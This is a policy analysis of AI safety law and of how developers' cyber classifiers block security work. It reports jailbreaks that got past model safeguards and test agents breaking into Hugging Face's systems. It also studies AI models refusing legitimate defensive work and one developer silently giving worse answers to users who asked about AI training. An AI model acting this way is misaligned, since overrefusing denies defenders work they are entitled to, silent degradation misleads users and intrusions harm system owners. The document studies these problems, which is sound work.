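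Such a claimant might quote the California and New York legislatures, which both found that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The phrase appears in the legislative findings rather than the operative rules, so it creates no enforceable duty, but it is useful evidence that lawmakers expected developers to take care. New York's act also preserves a large developer's ability to argue that another person was responsible for the harm, which is a useful defence in misuse cases because a criminal is always involved.

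A developer's failure to keep a promise in its own framework would probably help the claimant more than a breach of the statute. The developer will argue that a statutory breach is poor evidence of negligence because the legislatures meant to prevent catastrophes, not a week of cancelled appointments. It would have more trouble explaining why it failed to take a precaution it had itself called necessary.

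### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of misuse than the American statutes and sets no minimum number of deaths. It applies its heaviest model-level duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these with the act's "high-risk" systems, which the law identifies mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants. Systemic risk depends on what the model can do, whatever its developer intended. The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

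Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to secure the models against theft. The act's introductory recitals list offensive cyber capabilities, including help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, among the risks developers should consider, though Article 55 itself doesn't mention hacking.

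The Commission published the details in a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It describes the cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making them easier for malicious actors through automated vulnerability discovery or exploit generation. Its example mitigations include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and restricting access to vetted users.

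A developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the act. One that declines to sign must show compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign, but it has the same statutory duties as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which signed. The Commission can fine any of them, but developers owe these duties to the regulator, so a victim must rely on other law. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The proposal had defined duty of care for claims over AI.

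### Three ways to define a cyber risk

How much an American law burdens security work depends partly on how it defines cyber risk. Two users illustrate this, leaving aside the definition's casualty and damage figures. One is a tester whom a hospital has hired, under a signed contract, to attack its booking system. The other is an AI agent that the same hospital has authorised to scan its network overnight without supervision.

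Michigan's proposed law is the broadest. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) includes among its critical risks "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A model that writes an exploit for the tester has assisted her, and when the scanner breaks into a server, a model has conducted the break-in. The bill does not define "cyberattack", so it is unclear whether either act counts as one. Most people would say that an owner who commissions a test has not suffered an attack, but testers routinely talk of attacking systems, and disclose.io objects that the bill does not address who authorised the access.

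The bill contains one limit that disclose.io's survey leaves out. Harm inflicted by another person counts only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". This is in effect a test of capability gain, meaning what a model gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. It would let a developer answer routine questions about published flaws, but it doesn't consider whether the tester has permission, so it helps her only when her request is routine.

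California, New York and Illinois instead cover a model "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The hospital's tester falls outside this definition because she directs the work, but so does a criminal who directs the same work. If he asks for an exploit, checks it and runs it himself, the model has had human oversight, however much damage the attack does. The drafters included "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same definition, but did not extend it to hacking. SB 53's findings mention malicious use and AI-enabled hacking, but its operative cyber category leaves out much of the third-party misuse that a duty of care would have to address.

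The California wording also fits the overnight scanner badly. Nobody supervises the scanner while it works, so only the undefined word "cyberattack" and the harm threshold keep it out of the definition. The hospital could have someone approve each step, but would then lose much of the benefit of automation. The acts also don't explain what makes oversight "meaningful". A criminal who names a target and leaves the attack to run has arguably not supervised it, and GPT-6.2 Astra's unaided break-ins to the UK's simulated company network suggest that such attacks are now realistic.

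Connecticut keeps the human-oversight test but also defines "cyberattack". The definition requires access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that also impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. The tester and the scanner fall outside it if they keep to the agreed scope. So does a researcher who attacks a copy of a program on her own laptop, since she can authorise access to her own machine. The scanner would meet the definition if it strayed from the booking system into a supplier's payroll server and corrupted it, because it would have exceeded its authorisation and caused the required impairment.

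Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's definition to other legislatures, and that definition clearly handles authorisation best of the three. However, it does not count an intruder's silent copying of a million medical records as a cyberattack, because copying impairs neither their integrity nor their availability, though it might fall under theft. Like California's definition, it also does not cover a criminal who directs the model by hand. A drafter who wanted to cover criminals without covering testers could combine Michigan's "assisted by" with Connecticut's authorisation test, and add theft of data.

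Even with that definition, a developer would not know which users are testers working under contract. The contract is not part of the conversation, so a filter may still block the tester.

### NIST's draft guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, has acknowledged this problem. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, a guide to what the agency describes as voluntary best practices. The comment period closed in March 2025, and according to disclose.io, NIST had not published a final version by late August 2026.

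Appendix E deals with cyber misuse. In the passages disclose.io quotes, NIST suggests training models to refuse, filtering requests, requiring user accounts and monitoring their use, and releasing powerful capabilities in stages. A staged release could let "verified organizations and developers" use a model to find vulnerabilities before unverified users can.

NIST also concedes that these measures will catch honest users. People use models to write software, draft emails and probe systems for both research and crime, and a developer may be unable to tell which it is seeing "without additional context". According to the draft, this complicates refusals, filters and action against accounts, and monitoring "may still face similar challenges". Staged release gives the developer some context by identifying the user, but in many cases the developer needs to know whether the target's owner has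 agreed. It also favours people with employers. Disclose.io points out that independent researchers are the kind of unverified users whose requests look suspicious.

The draft recommends a safe harbour for outsiders who examine AI models in good faith. This protection would cover someone testing a model, but not someone using a model to test a hospital's security.

Voluntary guidance can matter in court even though nobody can be fined for ignoring it. Kierans and colleagues argue that American negligence law already gives voluntary AI standards some force, because courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was common. They cite a 1932 ruling against the owner of tugboats without working radio receivers, although most tugs then had none. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend weak safeguards just by showing that its competitors' were equally weak. Both sides in such a case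 would be relying on an unfinished NIST draft. The claimant would cite the precautions it lists, and the developer would cite NIST's admission that those precautions cannot reliably separate researchers from criminals.

The guidance can also become binding through the state laws. SB 53 requires each framework to address how the developer incorporates national standards and industry best practices. If a developer commits to one of NIST's suggestions in its framework, California can penalise the developer for not following it.

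### From statute to blocked request

Disclose.io uses the laws and the draft together to explain how a rule about catastrophes could end up stopping a routine security test. It presents every step of this argument as coming from the texts except the last, that state law will tighten developers' existing safeguards. On a closer reading, other steps may also be inferences.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
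| A large developer must write and follow a safety framework | In the California, New York and Illinois texts |
| The framework must track offensive cyber capability | Partly in the texts, which cover cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight; a wider category is the developer's choice |
| The developer must mitigate the risks it tracks | The texts require an account of how it applies mitigations, but leave the choice of mitigations open |
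| The mitigations will be blunt | NIST concedes that telling research from misuse is hard; that developers will respond by blocking both is inference |
| Developers will block more than they did before the laws | Inference |

An authorised test of a booking system will not meet the harm threshold of 50 people injured or a billion dollars of damage, and disclose.io accepts that, read literally, the laws do not cover ordinary vulnerability research. The laws also exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Explaining a well-documented flaw therefore falls outside the definition, though writing a new exploit for an unpublished one may not.

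Disclose.io replies that developers must plan around capabilities, before anyone knows how much harm a particular use will do. The skill that finds a flaw in a booking system may also find one in a power grid, and a filter processes the request before any harm occurs. This plausibly explains why a high threshold may not protect small tests, but it does not establish how many tests the laws will stop.

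There is little evidence on that. Developers were refusing offensive requests before any of these laws existed. Disclose.io also cites a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the investigators' first attempts at analysis, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. Disclose.io takes this as proof that the filters predate most of the measures. But SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, so the episode cannot show whether the statute caused the blocking or how developers would behave without one.

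The following month, OpenAI released the permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders while already subject to SB 53, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the theory. The California law evidently does not prevent a developer from relaxing its safeguards for people it has checked. It could affect everyone else differently, because a developer gains little credit under the act for answering an unverified tester and risks trouble if that person turns out to be an attacker. An explicit clause protecting authorised research, which disclose.io wants legislatures to add, would at least give the company's lawyers something to cite if an auditor asked why it had answered.

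### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI and that the accord's commitments are voluntary.

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

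Auditors need standards to audit against, so the January standards matter more than the December appointments. Standards that covered only whether a company had a misuse policy would add little to SB 53. If they covered how often its safeguards stopped attackers and how often those safeguards stopped defenders, the standards could provide the measure of reasonable care missing from the state laws.

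A company that misses either date breaks a promise but does not violate a statute. Lying about it is riskier, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers. A developer that announced an audit it had never commissioned could therefore face a penalty, even though the audit was optional.

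### Pending bills and federal preemption

Bills in several states could still change the definitions, but most have little time left. LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) dates the Michigan bill's last recorded action to 19 March 2026, and the bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of December. A similar Illinois bill, HB 3506, uses the same "assisted by" wording. It has been in committee since April 2025 and will lapse in January unless lawmakers revive it. In Massachusetts, an economic development bill went to a conference committee in July. The Senate version used California's wording and would also require an independent evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. New Jersey's proposal has a lower threshold of 25 deaths but does not name cyberattacks.

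Congress could override much of this. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026, provides that no state "may adopt or enforce" a law placing new substantive obligations on AI developers on the subjects the bill covers. Disclose.io reports that the bill contains no provision for security research and that, as of 24 August, no committee had scheduled a hearing. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 remains in force.

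Preemption would remove the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and with it a possible reason for developers to block too much. It might not remove liability for negligence. If a state court held for the first time that a developer owed a duty of care to a hacked hospital, the developer could argue that the state had imposed a new obligation. The hospital would answer that the court had only applied a long-standing duty to a new kind of defendant.

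## Deciding which security requests to block

The state laws let developers choose their own safeguards, so each developer has to decide which security requests its models will answer. It can start by sorting requests by how useful they are to attackers and to defenders. It then sets a boundary for what to block and decides what blocked users get instead. It also has to test whether its filter lets attacks through or stops honest work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a detailed account of how they did this, and they set the boundary in different places.

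### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it first released in June 2026, to sort security requests into four categories.

| Category | Two examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs to hide an intrusion | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; moving from one compromised machine to the next | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
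| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a known vulnerability; analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

The categories rank tasks by how much they would help a criminal compared with a defender, not by whether the user is honest. Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers far more, though it concedes that defenders regularly do some of them too. For example, a red team may disguise its tools to test whether the client's antivirus software detects them. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block this even if the client has agreed to it.

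A hospital's penetration tester does most of her work in the high-risk category. Anthropic also counts any security assessment of industrial control systems, core telephone networks or financial infrastructure as high-risk, whatever the technique. A hospital employee who reads the logs and installs the patches should rarely notice the classifiers.

These classifiers do not cover theft from cryptocurrency wallets or scams that involve no malware, though a victim might expect them to. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some related topics. A developer whose safety framework promises to block "cyber misuse" would be wise to say whether that includes fraud.

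### Which vulnerabilities a model may find

Looking for vulnerabilities is the first step in both repairs and attacks, so Anthropic decides which searches to block by how hard the flaws are to find. It wants Fable 5 to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, which it calls "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, and it treats searches for easier flaws as low-risk. If a criminal can find a flaw with another company's model, blocking him achieves little, while a defender who finds the same flaw can fix it. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation separately, partly because attackers can build exploits from public reports and patches.

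Which requests a developer should block changes as other models improve. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021, to illustrate capability gain, meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. A model that found the flaw at that time would have given an attacker something no other tool could provide, but every scanner now detects it, so a model that finds it today adds nothing. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a vulnerability search that Anthropic blocks when it launches a model might become acceptable within a year.

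The rule is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is until someone finds it. It also stops ordinary defenders from using the new model to find the flaws they need it for, since older models can find the rest. Anthropic reserves the ability to find those flaws for vetted organisations that use Claude Mythos 5, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

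Amazon researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. None of the findings was therefore high-uplift. But the US government had responded to the researchers' report with an export-control order, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

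### The safety margin

Anthropic says it blocks such ordinary work because the work falls within a "safety margin". Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests it considers probably harmless and allow only those that look clearly safe. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It said it knew this would frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

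The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks get users only slightly past the boundary. If the boundary is well short of the dangerous material, they reach nothing worse than routine security work, which is how Anthropic classed the Amazon result. A universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests, would get past the margin entirely. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

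The burden of blocking falls mainly on low-risk dual-use requests, which Anthropic says it does not find highly concerning. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged at launch that Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

### Trained refusals and OpenAI's response rates

Anthropic's four categories apply to its classifiers. A developer can retrain a classifier in weeks, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, or switch it off for a particular customer. To change a refusal trained into the model, the developer normally has to train the model further, as OpenAI did to make GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol.

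OpenAI uses both methods. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about security or biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model. The slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. On Sol and one other model, further classifiers monitor patterns of activity inside the model while it writes. If a pattern suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text, checks it, and either blocks it or lets it continue.

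OpenAI's boundary depends heavily on how much the model does by itself. The company lets the public use GPT-5.6 for debugging, for security education and for finding vulnerabilities when a person leads the work. It blocks long autonomous searches for vulnerabilities and chains of exploits against other people's live systems. In principle, GPT-5.6 could therefore help someone find an obscure flaw in code they paste in, which Anthropic's rule would block. An automated search of thousands of programs for flaws that are easy to find might satisfy Anthropic's rule but break OpenAI's.

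GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of advanced security requests in a test, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%. Trained refusals account for nearly all of this gap. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the test included requests to bypass authentication and gain higher privileges, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber responded to 57.3%. Researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests.

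Classifiers matter more when a user disguises the request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's tests of security jailbreaks.

The response rates measure how permissive the models are, not how well they distinguish defenders from attackers. One of OpenAI's sample requests asked for a Mac program that decrypts the browser's stored cookies without triggering the system's security prompts. A red team might use it to show a client what a thief could take, but a thief could use it to take over someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, and the other versions refused. A 95% response rate is safe only if OpenAI has vetted the users well. The test left out routine security questions, so the 1.5% figure doesn't mean that Sol refuses nearly every security question.

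### What changed in newer models

OpenAI tightened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, after concluding that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol in the same tests. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers risky, so which requests are blocked now depends partly on the account.

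OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra gives fewer unnecessary refusals than Sol, but that result covers harmless requests in general and is weak evidence about security research. OpenAI also kept its separate line of permissive models. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers in November.

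Anthropic's newer policy is similar to the one for Fable 5 but differs in some details. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October for models including Claude Opus 5.5, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but warns that classifiers may interrupt exploit validation and malware analysis. The warning about malware analysis is surprising because the Fable 5 list included it among the benign uses. Anthropic may have tightened its policy or may only be warning about false positives, but in either case a malware analyst without special access can't count on an answer.

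The phrase "your own source code" brings the policy closer to a test of authorisation. But an AI developer usually can't tell who owns the code a user pastes in, and attackers can download open-source software as easily as its maintainers can.

### Why rare attacks produce many false positives

Even an accurate classifier will block far more defenders than attackers if attacks are rare. In an invented example, a developer receives 10 million security requests, of which 10,000 (1 in 1,000) are malicious and 9,990,000 are legitimate. The developer can choose between two classifiers.

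| | First classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 2% | 10% |
| Malicious requests blocked | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Malicious requests missed | 500 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 199,800 | 999,000 |
| Share of all blocks that are correct | 4.5% | 1% |

The stricter classifier stops 400 more malicious requests and blocks 799,200 more legitimate ones, or 1,998 for each extra malicious request. A developer can work out this ratio for any pair of classifiers:

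extra wrong blocks per extra correct block = (increase in false positive rate ÷ increase in catch rate) × (legitimate requests ÷ malicious requests)

In this example, the stricter classifier wrongly blocks (0.08 ÷ 0.04) × 999, or about 2,000, more legitimate requests for each extra malicious request it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong block does and how much a correct one prevents. If each wrong block wastes $15 of a defender's time, the stricter classifier costs about $30,000 per extra malicious request stopped. That is well worth spending if each of those requests would have led to a ransomware attack on a hospital. But many attackers would have failed anyway or turned to another model. If only one in a hundred of the blocked malicious requests would have led to an attack, the cost rises to about $3 million per attack prevented.

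Because of the formula's last term, a stricter classifier blocks fewer legitimate requests for each extra malicious one when malicious requests are more common. Among accounts that have already aroused suspicion, perhaps 1 request in 10 is malicious. Using the stricter classifier on those accounts alone would block only 18 more legitimate requests for each extra malicious one. This is a good argument for what OpenAI did with Astra, as long as OpenAI's suspicions are reasonably accurate.

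The example treats each request separately, but security work usually takes many. If errors are independent, a defender who makes 20 requests in a session has a one-in-three chance of being blocked at least once by the first classifier, and an 88% chance with the stricter one. OpenAI expects an attacker to also need dozens or hundreds of turns to get meaningful help, and devising a new jailbreak for each turn would quickly become impractical. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Britain's AISI found some for security tasks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, though its testers had information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected to find more. A 95% catch rate on ordinary requests is therefore little reassurance against an attacker who has a working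 universal jailbreak.

A developer needs to test its safeguards on legitimate requests as well as attacks, because a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score on attacks alone. OpenAI's system card reports that the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of high-risk security cases in a deliberately difficult test. It also reports that Sol wrongly refused only about 1% of benign biology requests, but it gives no equivalent figure for security. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Without a false positive rate for security, an outsider can't tell how much of the additional blocked activity was legitimate.

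### What to offer instead of a block

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. OpenAI lets users of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry on a less capable model. Both arrangements make sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill. If Opus 4.8 can find a flaw, an attacker probably didn't need Fable 5 to find it. But ransomware can do plenty of harm without being sophisticated, so the fallback model needs its own safeguards.

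Users also need to know when the switch happens. At launch, Anthropic silently gave worse answers to people who asked Fable 5 for help with training advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that after an intense backlash, Anthropic began openly moving them to Opus 4.8. Silent substitution would be especially dangerous in security, because a tester might tell the hospital that its booking system was secure without knowing that a weaker model had checked it.

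A partial answer can serve some defenders better than an outright refusal. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how its models handle a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With standard access to GPT-5.5, the system might flag the chat and stop there, or the model might decline to write the exploit and offer a program that checks for vulnerable versions, along with rules for detecting attacks. With verified access, the same model wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber would.

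A version check may be all an administrator needs to decide whether to install a patch. A penetration tester needs proof that an intruder could get in, so providing only a version check leaves the main part of her job undone. A version checker can also help intruders find unpatched machines, but they can already get scanners that do this, so it adds little to their capabilities.

The model could also ask for context, such as who owns the target and whether the owner has agreed to the test. This would help users whose requests look suspicious only because they lack detail. But a criminal could lie, so the model should not provide an exploit based on an answer alone. The developer could ask for proof it can check, such as a code the user places on the target server. Even an unchecked answer could be a useful record, because a developer sued by a victim could show that the user had lied about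 having permission.

Asking for context works only if someone is there to answer. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action, but OpenAI says that a task sent through its API will stop. An unattended overnight security scan at a hospital would likewise have no one to answer a request for context. OpenAI's notice to blocked GPT-5.5 users suggested rephrasing the request, which helps defenders who worded it badly but also attackers looking for wording that gets through.

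### How wide the margin should be

The main argument for a wide margin is that allowing an attack can do much more harm than blocking a legitimate request. A wrongly blocked tester usually loses some time and may still get help from a weaker model, while a successful attack can close a hospital. A developer also knows least about a model at launch, before it has seen how people will try to get round the safeguards, and it can relax them later. Anthropic did this for biology in August 2026, when it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

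However, when nearly all requests are honest, even a small error rate produces many wrongful blocks, as the invented example shows. Attackers can also switch to open-weight models or illegal resellers, while many defenders must use the tools their employers approve. By August, Axios was reporting that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Blocks waste defenders' time and can delay the repair of flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

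In July, OpenAI argued more broadly that wide access to dual-use abilities did more good than harm, because its tests suggested that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-protected systems on their own. This argument soon weakened for the strongest models. By September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploit chains. The argument still holds for less capable models, and for work such as log analysis, which gives an attacker little however capable the model is.

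A single margin for all security requests is therefore hard to defend. A developer whose model is well ahead of its competitors has good reason to keep a wide margin around exploit development, at least for some months. It has much less reason to block someone who is fixing a known flaw, because misjudging that user would do little damage. It should also set a date for reviewing the margin, because it has more incentive to keep the margin wide than to narrow it. Losing customers gives it some incentive to narrow the margin, but a blocked tester is likely to give up or go elsewhere, whereas the victim of an attack might sue.

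## Measuring what blocking costs legitimate security work

Developers know how often their classifiers block requests, but they cannot be sure how many of the blocked users are defenders, and they publish little about either number. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers who send models legitimate requests and count the refusals, and from defenders who complain that their own requests were refused.

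### Refusals in a student competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional red teams. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the competition and the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3. It counted every prompt as legitimate because the event was a sanctioned exercise. The models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

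| Type of prompt | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Contains an attack term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% (11.2% without one) |
| Mentions authorisation | 21.8% (11.6% without it) |

Students who mentioned that they were on the defending team, or that the exercise was authorised, were refused at nearly twice the rate of those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers use them there. When the researchers removed the mentions of authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper describes rephrasing prompts that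 the models had refused, and if the researchers resubmitted only those, the rate could only fall. Students may also have mentioned authorisation mainly when they wanted something risky. In the paper's example, a student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

The researchers also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a predictor based only on attack terms and mentions of authorisation identified the refused one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor based on a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning did so 83% of the time. Refusals apparently depended on how closely the whole request resembled an attack, so defenders could not rely on avoiding a few words to prevent them.

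The refusal labels may not be fully reliable, because software assigned them by searching the answers for phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about hardening a server (mostly tightening settings and closing unneeded access) might well warn that an open port could be used for an attack, and the software would count that answer as a refusal. This may be why hardening ranks above malware analysis for refusals.

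Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had labelled 100 of them as refusals and the researchers labelled 70, and the two agreed on 160 answers. So 35 of the software's 100 refusals were wrong, and it missed 5 real ones among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds. But in the full set, the software labelled seven times as many answers helpful as it labelled refusals, so missed refusals matter more there. If the same error rates held, the true overall rate would be about 12.3%, almost exactly what they reported. The rates for particular tasks could still be quite wrong.

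Some comparisons also rest on very few prompts. The published percentages imply that about 120 prompts contained an attack term, about 130 mentioned authorisation, and about ten did both. The models refused half of that last group, which the paper treats as a striking result, but that is only about five refusals. The list of authorisation phrases includes the word "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program, could count as a claim of permission. All three models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence that the problem existed than of how big it is now.

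### Tests on newer models

Newer models do not seem to react so badly to claims of authorisation. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in March 2026, in which models from four developers attacked a vulnerable test system under instructions that described an authorised penetration test. None of them refused, so the description did not provoke refusals. Every run used the same description, so the experiment can't show whether it helped prevent them.

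A model can refuse harmless security work and still attempt attacks it should refuse, so a high refusal rate on legitimate work doesn't show that the model is protecting anyone. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to attack toy servers that appeared under the web addresses of real organisations such as hospitals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, although an attack would have harmed nobody. The researchers then inserted vulnerable pages into real websites of the same kinds, which they thought models should refuse to attack. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%. The researchers wanted the models to examine the target and then refuse, which happened in only 18 of 800 attempts.

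Safeguards can block legitimate security work even after a developer has vetted the user. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for vulnerabilities in 13 open-source Android apps and write exploits for them, using accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI had approved for security work. Anthropic's safeguards interrupted 24 of 96 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 (25.0%) and 42 of 99 with Opus 5 (42.4%). The researchers found no refusals in 177 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or in 99 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, but they had to search those transcripts for common refusal phrases, so they could have missed a refusal that was worded unusually.

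The Android work was offensive, since each agent had to produce a working exploit, but building and running the test also helped defenders by uncovering 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, which the researchers reported to the apps' maintainers. Of the 66 interrupted runs, 51 ended with the block. An agent working alone can't contact the developer to explain its task, so one false positive can waste the whole job. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents with restricted permissions, security refusals by Opus 5 ended 39 trials, more than any other kind of block by a developer, although this is a count and not a rate.

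Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) provides the clearest measure of lost work. In about half its tasks, an agent must find a flaw and write a file that crashes the program. In the rest, it must repair a flaw without breaking anything else. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.6% with verified access and 55.4% without it. If access was the only difference, blocking stopped the model from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise have completed. The full loss could be larger, because verified access does not remove every block.

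GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1% on the same test, while GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0%. Astra's average run lasted about four minutes and Sol's about twelve. Astra can break into a well-defended network, so OpenAI's broader refusals are a likelier explanation for its low score than a lack of skill, though the scores alone don't prove this.

### The Hugging Face investigation

None of the models in the competition study refused a log-analysis prompt, but models can refuse to analyze logs from a real attack, as the model-hosting company Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder left more than 17,000 recorded events. The responders wanted AI agents to use these records to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and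 separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face's responders first tried leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They say AI let them do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

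Anthropic's list of benign uses for Fable 5 includes log analysis and incident response, so a block here would be a false positive by that standard. But Hugging Face did not name the models that failed, and Fortune (2026) reported only that the Hugging Face team had tried one from a leading American company. Outsiders therefore can't tell which developer's safeguards were at fault or whether a narrower filter would have let the logs through.

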